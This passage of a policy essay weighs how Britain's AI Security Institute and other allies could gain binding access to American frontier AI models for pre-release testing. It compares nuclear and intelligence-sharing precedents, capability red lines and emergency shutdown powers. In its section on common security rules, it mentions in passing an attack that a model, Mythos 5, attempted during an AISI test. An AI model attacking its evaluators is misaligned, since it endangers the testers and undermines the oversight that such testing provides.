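In *IV. The Project*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He wanted the government to form a close alliance of democracies, which "might look like the Quebec Agreement". Britain would bring Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would bring their part of the chip supply chain, and other NATO members would bring their industry. A wider group of countries would share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

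Aschenbrenner summarises the Quebec Agreement correctly, but he does not mention how it ended or that the British veto infuriated Congress in 1947. He also wants the computing clusters built in the United States, which would put allies roughly where Britain was in 1943, contributing people and materials to plants on American soil. In a footnote he suggests avoiding the wartime mistake of hiding the project from Congress, but that would be hard to combine with an alliance as secret as the one made at Quebec.

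Belfield prefers a different model in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He proposes an allied public-private partnership like the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin is the lead contractor and allied governments share the costs. F-35 partners fall into three tiers according to how much they pay, and their tier affects how much technology they receive and how soon they get the aircraft. For AI, the partners would jointly buy a new generation of chips and train one frontier model as a pilot. Members could use the model through a central service, or the project could send the weights to licensed organisations in each country and monitor them, much as an enrichment plant supplies fuel to power stations.

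Belfield recalls that the United States shut Britain and Canada out of nuclear cooperation after the war, yet the partnership he proposes would probably give allies no vote. The US government would decide after informing or consulting them, and an unhappy member could complain or leave. Leaving would worry Washington only if the allies had an alternative. Belfield suggests they might build a rival project with Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from countries such as France. He calls this "very much a second-best alternative", partly because the East Asian allies rely on American protection. Being a partner in a joint programme doesn't guarantee continued access either. Washington expelled Turkey from the F-35 partnership in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles.

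Thurnherr proposes three tiers for what AI testing institutes share with one another. Institutes would share test software and definitions of an AI incident with their whole international network, and would decide case by case whether to share risk forecasts and detailed testing methods. They would keep reports of cyberattacks on developers and access to unreleased models out of the network, though they might share them with a particular ally. The access that AISI lost in September would therefore depend on a bilateral deal.

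Pistillo and Stix would grade warnings by how close a model has come to a dangerous capability. They propose a series of zones leading to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Developers would report each early sign as soon as their own tests revealed it. The institute receiving the report would protect it more strictly as the model neared the line, and classify it if necessary. Institutes would then exchange these warnings under existing arrangements for classified information. *Radical Optionality* also calls for secure channels through which governments can tell close allies about models' capabilities and risks. Warnings are fairly easy to promise because the sender gives up little, but an ally that receives nothing else has to trust that they are accurate.

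In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes that Congress create an independent agency to review frontier models for 30 days before release. The United States and its allies would recognise each other's security evaluations, then agree on common test standards and eventually align their export controls. Mutual recognition would spare companies from repeating similar tests in every country. But it might not help AISI, because an ally that accepts American results has a weaker case for running its own tests.

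### Eight terms, tested against 2026

The table estimates what eight possible terms would have done. These are guesses about how officials and companies would have behaved.

| Term | How it might read for AI | June directive | September request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative approval | Congress exempts named allied institutes from export controls on models | Prevented, for testers only | Little effect |
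| A list of what is shared | AISI gets every model above a set capability, some weeks before release | More costly | More costly |
| An entry test | An ally qualifies once its institute can test frontier models by itself | Perhaps shortened | No effect |
| Common security rules | Cleared testers work on an isolated network | Little effect | Little effect |
| Posted staff | British testers work inside CAISI | No effect | Softened |
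| Notice period | Thirty days' written notice | Delayed, perhaps until Washington backed down | Delayed past the September launches |
| Protection after termination | Both sides keep guarding what they received | No effect | No effect |
| Duties on developers | A company selling in Britain must let AISI test first | Little effect | Possibly prevented |

Congress wrote the law behind the 1958 nuclear agreement, and it could write a similar one for AI. An exemption for named institutes would probably have preserved AISI's access in June, because Anthropic could have kept one known laboratory connected even though it could not quickly sort all its users by nationality. Other British users would still have lost Fable 5. The exemption would have helped less in September, because companies can agree to an informal request even if the government has no power to order the same thing. Legislators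 might also tighten the rules instead, as they did in 1946, or resent giving a foreign institute special rights. And if the law merely allowed sharing, as the nuclear law does, a president could still decline to share.

An agreement could list what the allies share. The best precedent is UKUSA, under which the partners exchange six kinds of work by default and must tell each other when they withhold a method. A similar list for AI would have made both restrictions open breaches of an agreement, though it would not have prevented them. The American official who defended the September request could not so easily have called it existing policy. A list of named models would be out of date within months. A list based on capability would last longer, but someone would have to judge which models qualify, and American officials already use a classified threshold for their own testing. If they alone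 decided, they could shrink the list without formally breaking the agreement, much as their predecessors rationed information under the nine broad headings of 1948.

**An entry test** like the "substantial progress" rule for weapon designs would not have prevented either restriction, since AISI would surely have passed it. At most, it would have given Washington a ready-made group to exempt in June, when it did not want to exempt just one country. Newcomers would also struggle to pass it. Rasser says most allied institutes lack the model access, computing power and security-cleared experts that frontier reviews require. They could hardly gain the experience they need without models to test.

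**Common security rules.** UKUSA requires both partners to vet people to the same standard. For AI, cleared testers might work on an isolated network while the developer kept a record of what they did. This could have prevented accidents like the attack Mythos 5 attempted during an AISI test in July. But it might not have prevented the June directive, which barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees, or the September request, since the official who defended it gave reasons other than British security. Stricter rules might also require AISI to classify more of its findings, so that it could publish less and might need American permission to warn other allies.

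**Posted staff.** UKUSA partners post liaison officers to each other's agencies. CAISI could use visiting staff, since Rasser puts its own staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, roughly a tenth of what AISI spends. If British testers had been working there in September, they could have joined the American review, and AISI's wait would have mattered less. But in June they would have lost access too, because the directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States. The host can also shut visitors out at any time, as happened to the British scientists at Los Alamos when the McMahon Act passed.

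**Notice period.** The nuclear agreement requires a year's notice before either country stops sharing information, which is longer than most models stay at the frontier. Thirty days would suit AI better. In June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The directive lasted 18 days, so with 30 days' notice it might never have taken effect. But the worldwide shutdown put pressure on Washington to back down, and a notice period would have delayed that pressure. The date of the September request is not public, but if officials made it in the last week of August, 30 days' notice would have covered the launches on both 1 and 22 September. No government will wait a month if it believes a model is dangerous, so a notice clause would need an exception for emergencies, which officials could abuse.

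**Protection after termination.** The 2024 amendment obliges Britain and the United States to keep protecting nuclear secrets if their agreement ends. A similar term for AI could also let AISI keep using results it already had, for example to advise hospitals. Such a term would have changed little in 2026, when AISI needed access to new models more than old findings. It would help more while an agreement was in force, because a company may show testers more if they must keep its secrets even after the agreement ends. But the company could not easily check whether a former partner was doing so.

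**Duties on developers.** Parliament could require any developer that sells a frontier model in Britain to let AISI test it before release. This has no close precedent. The nearest, the 1958 article that let an American company sell Britain a submarine reactor, put no duty on the company. Under such a law, an American company would still have had to obey its own government in June, but in September OpenAI and Anthropic would have had a legal reason to refuse an informal request. As it was, they broke no British law by leaving AISI out. Companies might respond to the law by launching late in Britain or not at all, and Washington might retaliate against foreign regulation of American firms. A contract between AISI and each developer would provoke less resistance, but a company would probably insist on an exception for requests from its own government.

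An ally that wanted protection against both kinds of restriction would therefore need at least two of these terms. One would limit what the US government may order, and the other would create a duty that companies can cite when the government requests a restriction without ordering it.

### Bills in Congress and talks with Britain

The debate in Washington has mostly been about protecting American companies and users from the president. Adam Conner writes in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration took control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress. He wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court, and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule it. He calls two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts to address some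 of these issues. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. Conner's list of safeguards includes no guarantee for allies.

Allies would benefit indirectly from such safeguards, since a restriction that a court strikes down no longer binds anyone. But a new law could also make restrictions harder to challenge, because courts would have less reason to object to an order that Congress had clearly authorised. Conner accepts that Congress may have to give presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict models. The June directive had no such basis. According to Rasser, an Anthropic customer called Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded every legal authority it could rest on. The company invoked a doctrine that the Supreme Court had used in February to strike down Trump's emergency tariffs. If Congress does pass a law granting this power, allies should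 want their exemption written into it.

Talks between the two governments have produced more on defence than on testing. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a new partnership between an AI taskforce in the British Ministry of Defence and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. They plan to work on protecting critical infrastructure and on systems that both countries' forces can use together. The article appeared on 23 September, the day before Politico revealed the White House request, so the Pentagon was increasing its cooperation with Britain while another part of the US government was holding AISI back.

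The reversal in October gave AISI no new rights, because it left the choice to the developers.

American policy on allied access is also partly secret. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework for testing under the June executive order, but did not publish it. In mid-October it was still unknown whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Unless American officials have privately shown them the text, British negotiators cannot know whether they need an exception to it.

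### Leaks, emergencies and dependence

One objection to binding terms is that every additional holder of a secret might leak it. Belfield acknowledges this concern, citing the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, but adds that several of the other atomic spies were Americans. He proposes keeping the partnership's computers in the United States and putting American agencies in charge of security. That would work much better if members used the central service than if the project sent model weights to each country.

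The objection is weaker for testing. A tester who uses a model on the developer's servers does not hold a copy, and AISI already had this kind of access before September, so a binding promise would not have added another holder. Such a promise would make it harder to cut an ally off after a leak, but negotiators could address this by letting either side suspend access for the institute or people involved in a serious breach. Deciding what testers may pass on would still be difficult. Thurnherr notes that research into making models safer also makes them more reliable, so a finding meant to improve safety might also help a competitor.

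The host state also needs to be able to act quickly. If a model turned out to help amateurs make a dangerous virus, no president would let an agreement with Britain delay a shutdown, and Britain should not want the agreement to cause a delay. Rasser's plan would let an agency spend 72 hours checking a specific claim and then impose a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency published or delivered a written decision within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while an acute threat to national security could justify an emergency order.

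The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so this timetable's 30-day limit would not by itself have shortened it. The improvement would have come from giving officials milder options and requiring them to give reasons. Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. An agreement with allies could also keep approved testers connected during an emergency, unless they are the source of the danger, because they can help check whether a repair works. Officials might still declare an emergency too readily, and a foreign government would struggle to contest that in an American court. But the need for emergency powers does not justify the September request, because officials did not publicly claim an emergency then.

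Secure access could also make an ally more dependent, and so worse off if the promise failed, as Britain was when the United States cancelled Skybolt. Testing adds little to this risk, because AISI cannot examine American models without access to them, and much of its skill would apply to models from elsewhere. The risk is greater for hospitals or armed forces that build one model into their daily work. They need a substitute, even a worse one, and Washington has more reason to keep its word to an ally that has a substitute. Rasser wants allies to rely on an American review process but concedes that they are "routing around the United States for a reason".

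Belfield's partnership would make such a substitute harder to keep. If the pilot went well, the partnership could absorb the remaining private and national frontier projects, and chip companies might eventually sell their most advanced AI chips only to it. By giving up the projects they could fall back on if they left, members would lose most of their leverage over Washington.
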